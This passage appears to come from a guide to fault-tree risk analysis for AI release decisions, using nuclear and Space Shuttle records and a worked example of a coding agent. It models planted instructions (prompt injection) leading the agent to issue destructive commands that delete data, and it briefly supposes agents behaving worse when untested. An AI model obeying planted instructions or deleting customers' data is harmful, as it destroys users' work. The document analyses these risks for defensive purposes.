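| Losses per million tasks | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Tasks a month | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected losses a month | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| Chance of at least one loss in a month | 11% | 59% |

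The successor's expected losses are

(0.00005 + 0.0001) × 0.3 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 0.9

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.9), or about 59%.

The tenfold improvement reduces destructive commands only fourfold, from 6 to 1.5 per 10,000 tasks, because it doesn't reduce those caused by planted instructions. The reviewers' carelessness cancels most of that gain, so the risk per task falls by a quarter. With ten times as many tasks, the monthly risk is 7.5 times what it was. If the reviewers had stayed as careful as before, the customer could expect 0.3 losses a month and a 26% chance of at least one.

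The ranking of causes changes too. Planted instructions accounted for a sixth of the original risk and now account for two thirds. A ranking stays correct if all the figures are wrong by the same factor, but here only one of the agent's two errors became rarer. A developer that reused the old ranking would keep working on misreadings, even though a defence against planted instructions would now prevent twice as many losses.

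Two of the successor's figures are especially doubtful. By the 3/n rule used earlier, the developer would need about 60,000 realistic tasks without a misreading to show that the agent misreads no more than 0.5 tasks in 10,000. The developer has also only assumed that the rate for planted instructions stays the same. A model that has become better at following instructions might also be better at following an attacker's. If it obeyed planted instructions twice as often, expected losses would rise to 1.5 a month.

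### Repairs change the rate

Even for the same system, a past failure rate may be out of date, because people usually fix whatever caused the failure. In 2003 the Space Shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth after foam from its fuel tank had punctured a wing during launch. NASA then reduced the loss of foam and gave crews ways to inspect and repair damage or await rescue. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues) estimates that these measures cut the risk of losing a Shuttle to launch debris from 1 in 250 flights to 1 in 840. It attributes half of the reduction to the measures against foam loss and half to inspection, repair and rescue.

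Using the earlier rate for later flights would overstate the debris risk more than threefold, but leaving debris out of the tree because NASA had dealt with it would omit a risk that was still among the largest. A better estimate multiplies the old rate by the share of the risk that remains after the repair, then adds any risk the repair creates. For the coding agent, separating the backup password from the production password cut expected losses from 1.8 to 0.12 a month, so a loss rate recorded before that repair would be 15 times too high afterwards.

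Some repairs carry over to a successor better than others. A separate password for the backups works with any model. If the developer instead retrained the old model not to touch backups, a successor trained from scratch might touch them as often as the old model did before retraining.

A change made for unrelated reasons can raise a risk that people thought they understood. NASA stopped using Freon to apply the Space Shuttle's foam, in response to a government directive, and debris strikes unexpectedly became more frequent. According to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), this raised the total risk of losing a Shuttle and its crew by about 80%.

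### The 1975 reactor forecast

Nuclear power has the longest record for checking a large fault tree analysis. In 1966, before such analyses were common, General Electric estimated that one of its reactors had a one in a million chance of catastrophic failure each year. It got this figure by multiplying a 1 in 100 chance of failure for each of three subsystems. The far more thorough Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that US plants would have one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year).

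By the early 2010s, the world's nuclear reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents in that time, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues count five in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018), because they count the meltdowns of three reactors at Fukushima separately. Raju counts eight by adding smaller meltdowns, two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany.

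| Count | Accidents | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the 1975 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Raju | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 10 |

All three counts suggest that the forecast was too low, though the multiples make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the forecast had been right for every reactor in the world, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more about 4%. Chernobyl is a doubtful case, because the study covered US plants and the Soviet reactor had a very different design. Without Chernobyl, two accidents remain, and the chance of two or more would have been about 17%, so that result would not be surprising. The record for US plants alone contains one accident, Three Mile Island. With a single accident, the usual 95% interval for the expected number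 runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, which gives almost no information about the rate.

Raju argues that the Fukushima reactors should count separately because each contributed its own years of operation to the total. That is right for calculating a rate per reactor. But the three meltdowns had one cause, so they are closer to a single event as evidence of how often such causes occur.

Benjamin and colleagues also ask which of the accidents the study's analysts had allowed for. At Three Mile Island, poor diagnostic equipment in the control room helped turn a fault into a meltdown, and the analysts had left this out. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that no risk analysis then covered. Only Fukushima came from a known type of risk, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the forecast. On this reading, the study's estimates were reasonable for the branches it included,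 but it underestimated the overall risk because other branches were missing. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on classifying the accidents after they happened and then comparing the forecast with the single accident that remains. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk too.

Critics had questioned the study before these accidents. A review group under Harold Lewis reported on it in 1978, and in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island, the NRC (1979) responded that it did not regard the study's estimates of overall risk as reliable. The NRC still supported wider use of the method in regulation. According to GAO (1985), the audit office of the US Congress, the official inquiries into Three Mile Island also recommended the method as the best available tool for finding out how serious accidents could happen. The remaining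 worry was that regulators and industry would rely too much on the overall risk figures.

### Old reactors and new designs

Raju mainly criticizes the estimates for newer reactor designs, which raise the same question as estimates for a new AI model. The French company Areva estimated that core damage would occur about once in 1.4 million reactor-years in its EPR reactor, and the American company Westinghouse estimated about once in 2 million for its AP1000. Indian officials gave a figure of once in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam.

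Raju begins by treating all accident frequencies as equally likely and then updates on the number of accidents. For n accidents in T reactor-years, the probability of a frequency λ is then proportional to

λ^n × e^(−λT)

Even under assumptions that favour the industry, the probability that the true frequency is 1 in 10 million or lower is less than one in a billion billion. Raju reports that the conclusion holds even if safety improved exponentially over time or differed considerably between regions.

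The calculation leaves little doubt that past reactors were far less safe than that. But none of the eight accidents involved an EPR or an AP1000, and the manufacturers claim that these designs are better. Refuting that claim from the old record requires an assumption about how much better a new design could be. Raju has stronger support for concluding that India's own operating experience is too short to justify strong claims about its future reactors.

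Evidence from US nuclear reactors suggests that large improvements are possible. Wheatley and colleagues used precursor scores to track the reactors' risk over time. Their estimate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, a drop they attribute to the repairs and lessons that followed. They conclude that the current frequency at US plants is below 1 in 10,000 and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000, in line with the plants' own risk models.

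This is a better test than counting meltdowns because it uses many more events. But the scores come from the same kind of risk model that the test is supposed to check, so the test isn't independent. Wheatley and colleagues also cite a finding that the NRC's models missed 30% of the significant US precursors between 2000 and 2010. Engineers had modelled the reactors involved for decades, so a model's structure can be incomplete even for the system it was built for.

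### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle flew much less than the world's reactors ran, but its risk per flight was so high that two losses were enough to rule out some early forecasts. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA's Bryan O'Connor says that before the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, the agency estimated the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 10,000 flights. Benjamin and colleagues list other forecasts, including 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 from an analysis by Wiggins, 1 in 131 from a study of limited scope, and 1 in 35 from Weatherwax. If the risk per flight is constant, these forecasts imply the following for the first 129 flights, in which NASA lost two Shuttles.

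| Forecast per flight | Expected losses | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.008% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 131 | 1.0 | 26% |
| 1 in 35 | 3.7 | 89% |

The losses are strong evidence against the two most optimistic forecasts. They don't distinguish a risk of 1 in 131 from one of 1 in 35, a nearly fourfold difference, because even at 1 in 35 there was a 28% chance of two losses or fewer.

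However, the risk changed over the life of the programme. Near its end, NASA's Teri Hamlin used the agency's latest fault trees and event trees, which reflected what it had learned from both accidents, to calculate the risk at important points since the first flight. Orr (2015) cites the results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for one of the last. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) shows that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after the two accidents had exposed them. Benjamin and colleagues put the reduction at about 40% after *Challenger* and 35% after *Columbia*.

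Benjamin and colleagues also fit smooth curves to the chance of loss for the Shuttle and three families of rockets, and find that it typically halves after about 40 flights. The curves may describe a long programme well enough, but Hamlin's steps are the better guide to what a developer should expect from uneventful use, because the Shuttle's first 24 successful flights did little to make the 25th, in which *Challenger* was lost, any safer.

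Benjamin and colleagues repeated the reconstruction as if neither accident had happened, to see how much a careful analyst could have known at the time. They replaced the early probabilities of debris damage and booster failure with the much lower present-day values. Just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the risk in the original reconstruction was about five times this new estimate. Before the 87th flight, it was still about three times the new estimate, even though NASA had by then learned from *Challenger*. A limited study in 1998, five years before *Columbia*, gave a risk of 1 in 234.

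The factor of five is a ratio between two outputs of the same model, so flight experience does not confirm it directly. It also covers only dangers that eventually destroyed a Shuttle, so both figures omit any others that NASA never discovered. The reconstruction fits the flight record, though loosely. At a 1 in 12 risk of loss per flight, the Shuttle would have had about a 12% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss.

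Hamlin, Canga and colleagues say that their 2009 estimate of 1 in 85 agrees well with the historical rate of 1 in 65. This agreement is weak support for the model, because NASA built it after both losses, knowing their causes. The two figures also describe different things, since the estimate was for the Shuttle as it flew in 2009, after the repairs, while the historical rate includes all the flights before the repairs.

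Benjamin and colleagues want engineers to add a margin to their estimates for unknown or underrated risks. Total risk was initially about 10 times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family of rockets, which engineers developed in great haste, 3 times for the American Atlas, and 4 to 10 times for reactors at the time of the 1975 study. Multiplying the successor agent's expected losses by 3 to 10 would raise them from 0.9 a month to between 2.7 and 9. A margin like that is a useful warning, but it would rest on evidence from rockets and reactors, which may not apply to software.

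### AI failure rates before and after release

AI developers could run this kind of check much faster than NASA, since a popular system completes more tasks in a day than the Shuttle made flights in 30 years. But they need a way to relate test results to results in use. In 2025 Touzet and colleagues still listed validated mappings from laboratory evaluations to real-world risk as a priority for future work. Jackson and colleagues note that developers have no standard template for reporting evaluations, which makes results hard to compare across models and companies.

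Jones and colleagues did not check their rare-behaviour forecasts against requests from real users. Neither Dai and Kantarci nor Edge Case Research reported comparing predictions for self-driving cars with crash records. The GPT-4o update shows that a favourable trial can mislead, but not by how much. None of this work provides a factor for correcting a test result before using it in a fault tree.

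A developer can make the comparison on its own system. Suppose the original coding agent misread 5 tasks in 10,000 in tests, and the logs after release show 11 in 10,000. The developer might conclude that the tests were too easy or that the agent behaves worse when nobody is testing it. Before doing so, it should compare the two sets of tasks. In the tests, 2% of requests were ambiguous. If 5% are ambiguous in real use, and the agent's error rates on ambiguous and clear requests are the same as before, the overall rate should be

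0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

or 11 in 10,000. The agent's behaviour would then have carried over from the tests perfectly well, and the error would lie in the forecast of what customers would ask. If the mix of requests were the same as in the tests, the doubled rate would point to the agent, or to tests that had missed something about real requests.

This comparison works only if the developer defines misreadings the same way and looks for them equally hard before and after release, and records which version of the model handled each task. A new version of the agent may appear to make fewer errors than the old one because customers first try it on easy work. The developer can compare the two more safely by giving both the same tasks in a copied system, then checking the difference again after release.

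A developer can measure how often a barrier fails sooner than it can measure how often losses occur. In its first month, the successor is expected to issue about 150 destructive commands, of which reviewers approve about 45. That is enough to estimate the approval failure rate as 30%, give or take 7 percentage points, and to reject the old figure of 10%. There is a 41% chance that no loss occurs in that month, so a developer that watched only for losses could easily miss the rise in approval failures.

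### Checking models of catastrophes

None of this works for an outcome that must never happen. Jackson and colleagues contrast AI with flooding, where insurers can compare their models with records of past floods. The AI catastrophes that risk analysts most want to estimate have not occurred, and events that might serve as near misses are poorly documented. Validating a risk model requires comparing it with the very outcomes it is meant to help prevent. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested several partial remedies but did not resolve this problem.

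One is back-testing, which means building the model from what people knew at some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. The model must leave out anything learned after that date, because a model that includes the lessons of an accident will appear to predict it. NASA's 2009 estimate would fail this requirement. For AI, the best candidates for back-testing are frequent, less serious failures, such as a destructive command whose effects were reversed from a backup. Accurate forecasts of these failures would give some reason to trust the model's estimate for a catastrophe that follows the same path. This approach has some basis, since Wheatley and colleagues note that every major nuclear accident had forerunners. It is much less useful for a scenario such as Barrett and Baum's, in which an AI becomes capable of things that no earlier system could do.

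Another remedy is to validate parts of the fault tree. Some developers run uplift studies, which measure how much unrestricted access to an AI model improves, for example, novice hackers' performance on a challenge. An analyst could record the tree's estimate of that improvement, run the study, and compare the two before using the new data in the tree. This is probably the most practical of the suggestions, because the event occurs often enough in an experiment to be counted.

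But a fault tree can be wrong even when all its parts are right, as the Fukushima generators and the coding agent's shared password show. Analysts therefore also need to validate combinations of events, especially those under an AND gate, and keep looking for missing branches, which testing the existing branches cannot reveal.

Workshop participants also proposed judging a risk model by its internal behaviour. If the result hardly changes when an input varies widely, an error in that input matters less. If the inputs keep the same ranking by importance when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least coherent. These checks take little effort and can show that a model is fragile, but a model that omits the most likely cause of an accident could still pass them all.

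Jackson and colleagues are more hopeful about building several models on different assumptions and comparing them. Weather forecasters do this, and they improve their forecasts by giving more weight to the models that have performed well, which they can judge because they soon see the actual weather. Risk models for an unreleased AI system can't be weighted this way because there are no outcomes to check them against. Several models may also agree simply because their builders read the same papers. Agreement on a narrower question, such as which of two safeguards reduces the risk more, is easier to defend, because models that disagree about the total risk can still rank the safeguards the same way.

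### Transferring only the structure

Because the numbers often fail to carry over, an analyst might reuse only the structure of an old tree and estimate every probability again. In a discussion of what developers should disclose, workshop participants suggested that a risk model's structure is often more useful to others than its values, which are more sensitive and less transferable. This was a judgement by specialists about sharing information, and they did not test it against forecasts.

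The history of engineering gives some support to the idea that knowledge of how past systems failed carries over to a new system better than their failure rates do. The NRC rejected the overall figures in the 1975 reactor safety study but kept its method. The American Delta rocket is a more direct example. Its engineers developed it from the Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches. To lower that failure rate, they used what they knew about which parts had failed and how, and replaced the unreliable ones. Benjamin and colleagues find that Delta, unlike Soyuz and Atlas, began with almost no extra risk from unknown causes. But Delta is a single case, and it kept much of Thor's design, which made the old failures unusually informative.

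The tree's structure needs checking too. The 1975 study's trees lacked important causes of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and a change in an AI system's permissions can create new paths to harm. If the successor agent could approve routine commands itself, for example, some destructive commands would never reach a reviewer. Re-estimating the reviewers' failure rate would not correct a tree in which every command still went to a reviewer.

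If the same backups remain in place and the successor has no access to them, the developer has good reason to keep the rate of 1 in 50, or whatever its restore tests support. It should measure misreadings and responses to planted instructions again for the new model. The approval rate is the hardest to estimate before release, because reviewers may become careless only after months of mostly harmless requests. The developer could run a trial with a realistic volume of requests, including a few destructive commands, and repeat it after release. Reviewers will probably perform better in a short trial than they will six months later, so the developer should also calculate the result with a failure rate well above the one it measured.

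## Reviewing a fault tree before a release decision

Someone other than the people who built a fault tree should review it before the developer decides on release, because if the builders overlooked a cause while drawing the tree, they will probably overlook it again when they check it. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues said that an organisation that provides services to a developer should not later audit that developer.

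### Five checks, in order

The reviewer first checks that the top event matches the release decision, because correct numbers don't help if they are for the wrong event. Suppose the developer must decide whether to sell the coding agent to 1,000 companies for a year, but the tree gives the chance that one company loses data in one month. The tree fails the check until someone converts the result to cover all 1,000 companies for the full year. It also fails if the developer's rule is to withhold any model that gives attackers "meaningful" help, since no probability can show whether a model has met that condition. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers' rules contain vague qualifiers like this, often without a clear baseline for comparison.

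Next, the reviewer traces every number to its source. A good source that measures a different event is harder to notice than a missing source. For example, Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which automated AI phishing achieved a click-through rate of 54%, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. A tree that used 54% as the chance of breaking into a company would fail the check, because someone who clicks a phishing link has not necessarily given away their password. Numbers based on judgement can pass if the developer has recorded who made the judgement, what evidence they used and how confident they were.

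The third check is for shared causes. For every AND gate, the reviewer asks what could make two inputs happen together and how the developer has tested for it. The coding-agent tree fails this check if it multiplies 1 in 10 by 1 in 50 and nobody has tried to restore data after deleting everything the agent's password gives access to. A common-cause model can fill some gaps in the testing, but testing the barriers together gives better evidence.

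The tree's reviewer then changes the assumptions within plausible limits to see whether the causes keep their ranking. In the original tree, misreadings cause five times as many losses as planted instructions, but this assumes that command reviewers approve one in ten destructive commands from either cause. If they approve one in 20 of the commands that result from misreadings and half of those that attackers have disguised, misreadings cause 0.5 losses per million tasks and planted instructions cause 1. The total rises only from 1.2 to 1.5, but the ranking reverses. A developer that planned to spend its whole safety budget on misreadings should first find out how command reviewers handle disguised commands.

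Finally, the reviewer asks for a list of omitted branches, with the reason for each omission and a rough upper limit on the risk it could add. The tree fails review if it has no such list, or if it has a box marked "other causes" with a probability of zero. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) suspect that fault trees and event trees alone are too simple to give much insight into catastrophic AI risks, which involve interacting technical, economic and political factors, and they advise companies to use several techniques. A reviewer can follow this advice on a small scale by searching for hazards with another method before looking at the tree, so that the existing branches don't limit the search. For the coding agent, this might reveal that the backup system deletes old copies after 30 days.

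### Testing how far the result moves

The fourth check is a simple sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a result changes when its inputs change. The usual first step is to vary one input at a time and keep the others at their original values. With all inputs at their original values, the result is 0.12 expected losses a month. The ranges below are invented.

| Input | Range | Expected losses a month |
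|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads the task | 1 to 10 in 10,000 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
| Agent follows a planted instruction | 0.1 to 10 in 10,000 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Human approval fails | 1 in 20 to 1 in 2 | 0.06 to 0.6 |
| Backup fails | 1 in 100 to 3 in 10 | 0.06 to 1.8 |

The backup has the largest effect, so the developer should test it first. But varying one input at a time doesn't show what happens when several are wrong together. With all four at their highest values, the tree gives 30 losses a month, far more than in any single row.

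When several inputs change together, it is not obvious how much of the effect to attribute to each. Suppose the chance that approval fails rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the chance that the backup fails rises from 0.02 to 0.3. Expected losses then go from 0.12 to 9 a month. Changing approval first adds 0.48 losses, but changing it after the backup adds 7.2. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages an input's effect over every possible order:

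Approval: (0.48 + 7.2) / 2 = 3.84

Backup: (8.4 + 1.68) / 2 = 5.04

The two shares add up to the full increase of 8.88, and the backup ranks first.

To test whether this ranking is stable, the analyst repeats the calculation with other experts' estimates. If a second expert expects reviewers to approve every command and the backup to fail one time in ten, the total is 6 losses a month. Approval now accounts for 3.24 of the increase and the backup for 2.64, so the ranking is unstable. The developer should find out why the experts disagree before choosing between the two safeguards. This kind of check, which workshop participants proposed, would miss a mistaken belief that the experts share, because their estimates would still produce a stable ranking.

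### Ranking safeguards and staying below a limit

A tree can be good enough for choosing safeguards but not for showing that a system is safe to release. Suppose the coding agent starts with both weaknesses, a shared password and reviewers who read only the agent's summary. The developer can give the backups a separate password, show reviewers the command itself, or do both. The developer will accept at most one loss in six months, or about 0.17 a month.

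| Safeguards | Expected losses a month | If destructive commands are ten times as common | If a missing branch adds one loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9 | 90 | 10 |
| Reviewers see the command | 1.8 | 18 | 2.8 |
| Separate password | 0.6 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Both | 0.12 | 1.2 | 1.12 |

The separate password does better than the change for reviewers in every column of the table, so the developer can choose it first even if the tree badly underestimates the number of destructive commands or lacks a branch. But only one figure in the table is below the limit, and either error would raise it above the limit.

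To show that the risk is below a limit, the developer needs an upper bound, a figure that the true risk is unlikely to exceed. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods in effect give lower bounds because they cover only some of the scenarios. A lower bound above the limit is a good reason not to release a system, but if the lower bound is below the limit, the true risk could still be on either side of it.

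An upper bound on the tree's result requires cautious values for the uncertain inputs, conditional probabilities that allow for barriers failing together, and an allowance for missing branches. The 95th percentile of 0.1 losses a month, from simulating 3,000 clean agent tasks and 150 successful restores, is not such a bound because it reflects uncertainty about misreadings and the backup but holds the other two inputs fixed and makes no allowance for missing branches.

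The allowance for missing branches is the hardest part, because nobody can measure an event they have not thought of. A trial of the whole system avoids this problem because it counts losses from any cause. The limit corresponds to one loss in 600,000 tasks, so by the 3/n rule, 1.8 million realistic tasks without a loss would support the claim that the agent is within it. Eighteen customers would complete that many tasks in a month. However, an agent with a true rate of 1.2 losses per million tasks, which is within the limit, would have only a 12% chance of completing the trial without a loss. Most developers would therefore need a longer trial that allows for a few losses, preferably run in copies of customers' systems.

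### Comparing several models

A reviewer can also ask a second team to model the same top event without seeing the first tree. Jackson and colleagues note that differences between the two models show which assumptions matter most. If one team's model of the coding agent gives 0.12 losses a month and the other's gives 1.8, the teams may have made different assumptions about whether the backups share a password with the production database. It would be better to check the customer's settings and discard the model that doesn't match them than to average the two, because the average of 0.96 would describe neither kind of customer.

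When nobody can settle the disagreement between two models, the reviewer should check whether it affects the release decision. If their risk estimates differ tenfold but are both below the limit, the disagreement may not affect the release. If only one estimate is below the limit, the developer has not shown that the risk is below it, even if many other models agree with the lower estimate.

### What the law requires

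The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring what a quantified fault tree provides. The relevant chapter covers the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act classifies as posing "systemic risk". Developers that sign the Code commit to a framework for keeping these risks acceptable, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They also commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each of these risks, according to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

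The Code has separate requirements for risk modelling and risk estimation. It calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define them and that experts have not agreed on what they are. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accepts less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A developer could therefore use a fault tree, but the Code does not require one. It probably does not require a numerical probability either, since an estimate of likelihood can also be a category such as "unlikely". Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission will start enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

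California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and publish their risk assessments. Jackson and colleagues summarise its definition of catastrophic risk as a risk that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Those figures set a threshold for the severity of the harm, but only the word "plausibly" refers to its likelihood.

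New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms, such as AI-assisted bioweapon development, and to report critical safety incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). As Jackson and colleagues describe them, neither of the two state laws requires a fault tree or sets a maximum probability of harm.

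### What developers publish

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues found that developers' thresholds for cyber risk generally lacked probabilities, although a few contained other numbers. Magic, which develops AI for coding, would consider its threshold crossed if a model made it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new vulnerabilities or break critical infrastructure. Meta's framework refers to vulnerabilities that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but OpenAI later dropped this figure.

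Thresholds like these are easier to test than "meaningful help", and they could inform basic events in a fault tree. They can't replace the tree because they don't measure how many attackers would use the cheaper method or how often they would succeed. Touzet and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that public risk estimates mostly measured what models can do, which is a source of risk rather than the risk itself.

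Neither review describes a developer that has published a fault tree with probabilities for a release decision. Both predate the first reports under Anthropic's new policy, so they are not evidence of whether those reports contain such trees. The policy took effect in February 2026 and, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026), relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports. A reader of any risk report can check for a defined top event, a probability with a source for each basic event, and a rule for combining them, none of which a capability score provides.

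### Threshold networks, safety cases and guarantees

Jackson and colleagues want developers to replace yes-or-no capability thresholds with Bayesian networks. An analyst starts with a threshold stated in words, such as AI changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond, and breaks it into measurable variables. For phishing, these include how realistic the messages are, how well attackers can target them and how automated the attack is. The network gives a probability for each level of risk, such as "high" or "intolerable". Analysts can also set the outcome to "intolerable" and work backwards to the variables most likely to have produced it. The phishing study illustrates the method and does not propose a definitive threshold.

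Jackson and colleagues consider fault trees too static for monitoring AI systems that adapt. This criticism is fair if nobody revises the tree after release. A network is easier to update, but Jackson and colleagues accept that analysts must regularly review its structure as well as its numbers, and that standard networks cannot represent feedback loops. Neither method can determine how much risk is tolerable, which they call a societal question.

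A fault tree can be used as evidence in a safety case. The safety case divides a main claim, such as "the coding agent will cause no more than one loss in six months", into smaller claims, with arguments and evidence for each. The tree could support the claim that the developer has found and estimated the main hazards, while restore tests support the claim about the backup. The case should also list defeaters, which are conditions that would undermine the argument, such as a shared password.

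Touzet and colleagues warn against letting a safety case replace the fault tree. People writing a safety case look for enough evidence to show that the system is safe, so they may never explore all the ways it could fail. Leveson has argued that this encourages confirmation bias and that they should try to show that the system is unsafe. A safety case that combines many claims also requires very high confidence in each one. If it depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 99% confident in each, the developer can be only about 90% confident that all ten are true.

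For the most severe harms, Touzet and colleagues want firm guarantees as well as probabilities. They found both in all five industries they reviewed. An aircraft must be able to climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely such a failure is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probability estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of some AI harms must also be zero. They concede that this cannot be proven for today's models, and they call for research into AI systems that are provably safe.

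The precedents support requiring protection against specified failures, which is a weaker demand than zero probability of an accident. A certified aircraft can survive the specified engine failure but may still crash for another reason. Developers can already apply this idea to the systems around a model. If the coding agent's account has no permission to delete backups, that protection does not depend on how the model behaves. The tree then needs an event for someone setting the permission incorrectly, but a permission setting is easier to test than the model's behaviour. A developer could require this protection for every customer and use probabilities for the remaining risks.

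### Updating the tree after release

The developer should decide before release what to log, because it may be impossible to recover the data later. For the coding agent, the log should contain:

- the number of tasks, the kind of request and the version of the model
- every destructive command, including those that reviewers stopped
- every planted instruction that anyone finds, whether or not the agent obeyed it
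- every attempt to restore data, and whether it worked
- changes to permissions, tools, approval rules and backup settings
- losses and near misses that fit no branch of the tree

Some of these records provide new estimates for the basic events, while others show whether the assumptions behind the tree still hold. Workshop participants recommended tracking the assumptions behind each number and reviewing them when the evidence changes, for example after a new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable model. Reviewing the tree only on a fixed schedule could leave it out of date for months or waste effort when nothing has changed.

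The developer should revise a probability in the fault tree when the event is the same but its frequency has changed. Suppose reviewers approved six of 60 destructive commands before release and 15 of 60 in the month after. If the true rate were still 10%, the chance of 15 or more approvals would be about 1 in 1,500. Pooling the two periods would give 17.5%, but the reviewers' behaviour has almost certainly changed, so the developer should use the recent figure of 25% and find out why it rose. Pooling would be reasonable if reviewers had approved only seven of the 60 commands after release.

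A single loss is weaker evidence and doesn't refute the original tree, which gives a customer an 11% chance of at least one loss in a month. Two losses in a month have a probability of about 0.7%, low enough to justify checking the whole tree. But among 1,000 customers, about seven would have two losses in the same month by chance, so the developer should compare the total across all customers with the expected 120 losses before concluding that one customer's tree is wrong.

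The developer should redraw the tree when the paths to harm have changed, for example because the agent can now approve its own routine commands or a barrier no longer exists. It should also redraw the tree if an investigation finds that two barriers share a cause, or that a loss fits no branch. For example, if a customer's backups expired before anyone noticed the missing records, and no branch covers that loss, the tree needs a new one even if the total number of losses matches the old tree's prediction. The developer should not use the old result to claim that the risk is below the limit until it has redrawn the tree and reviewed it again.
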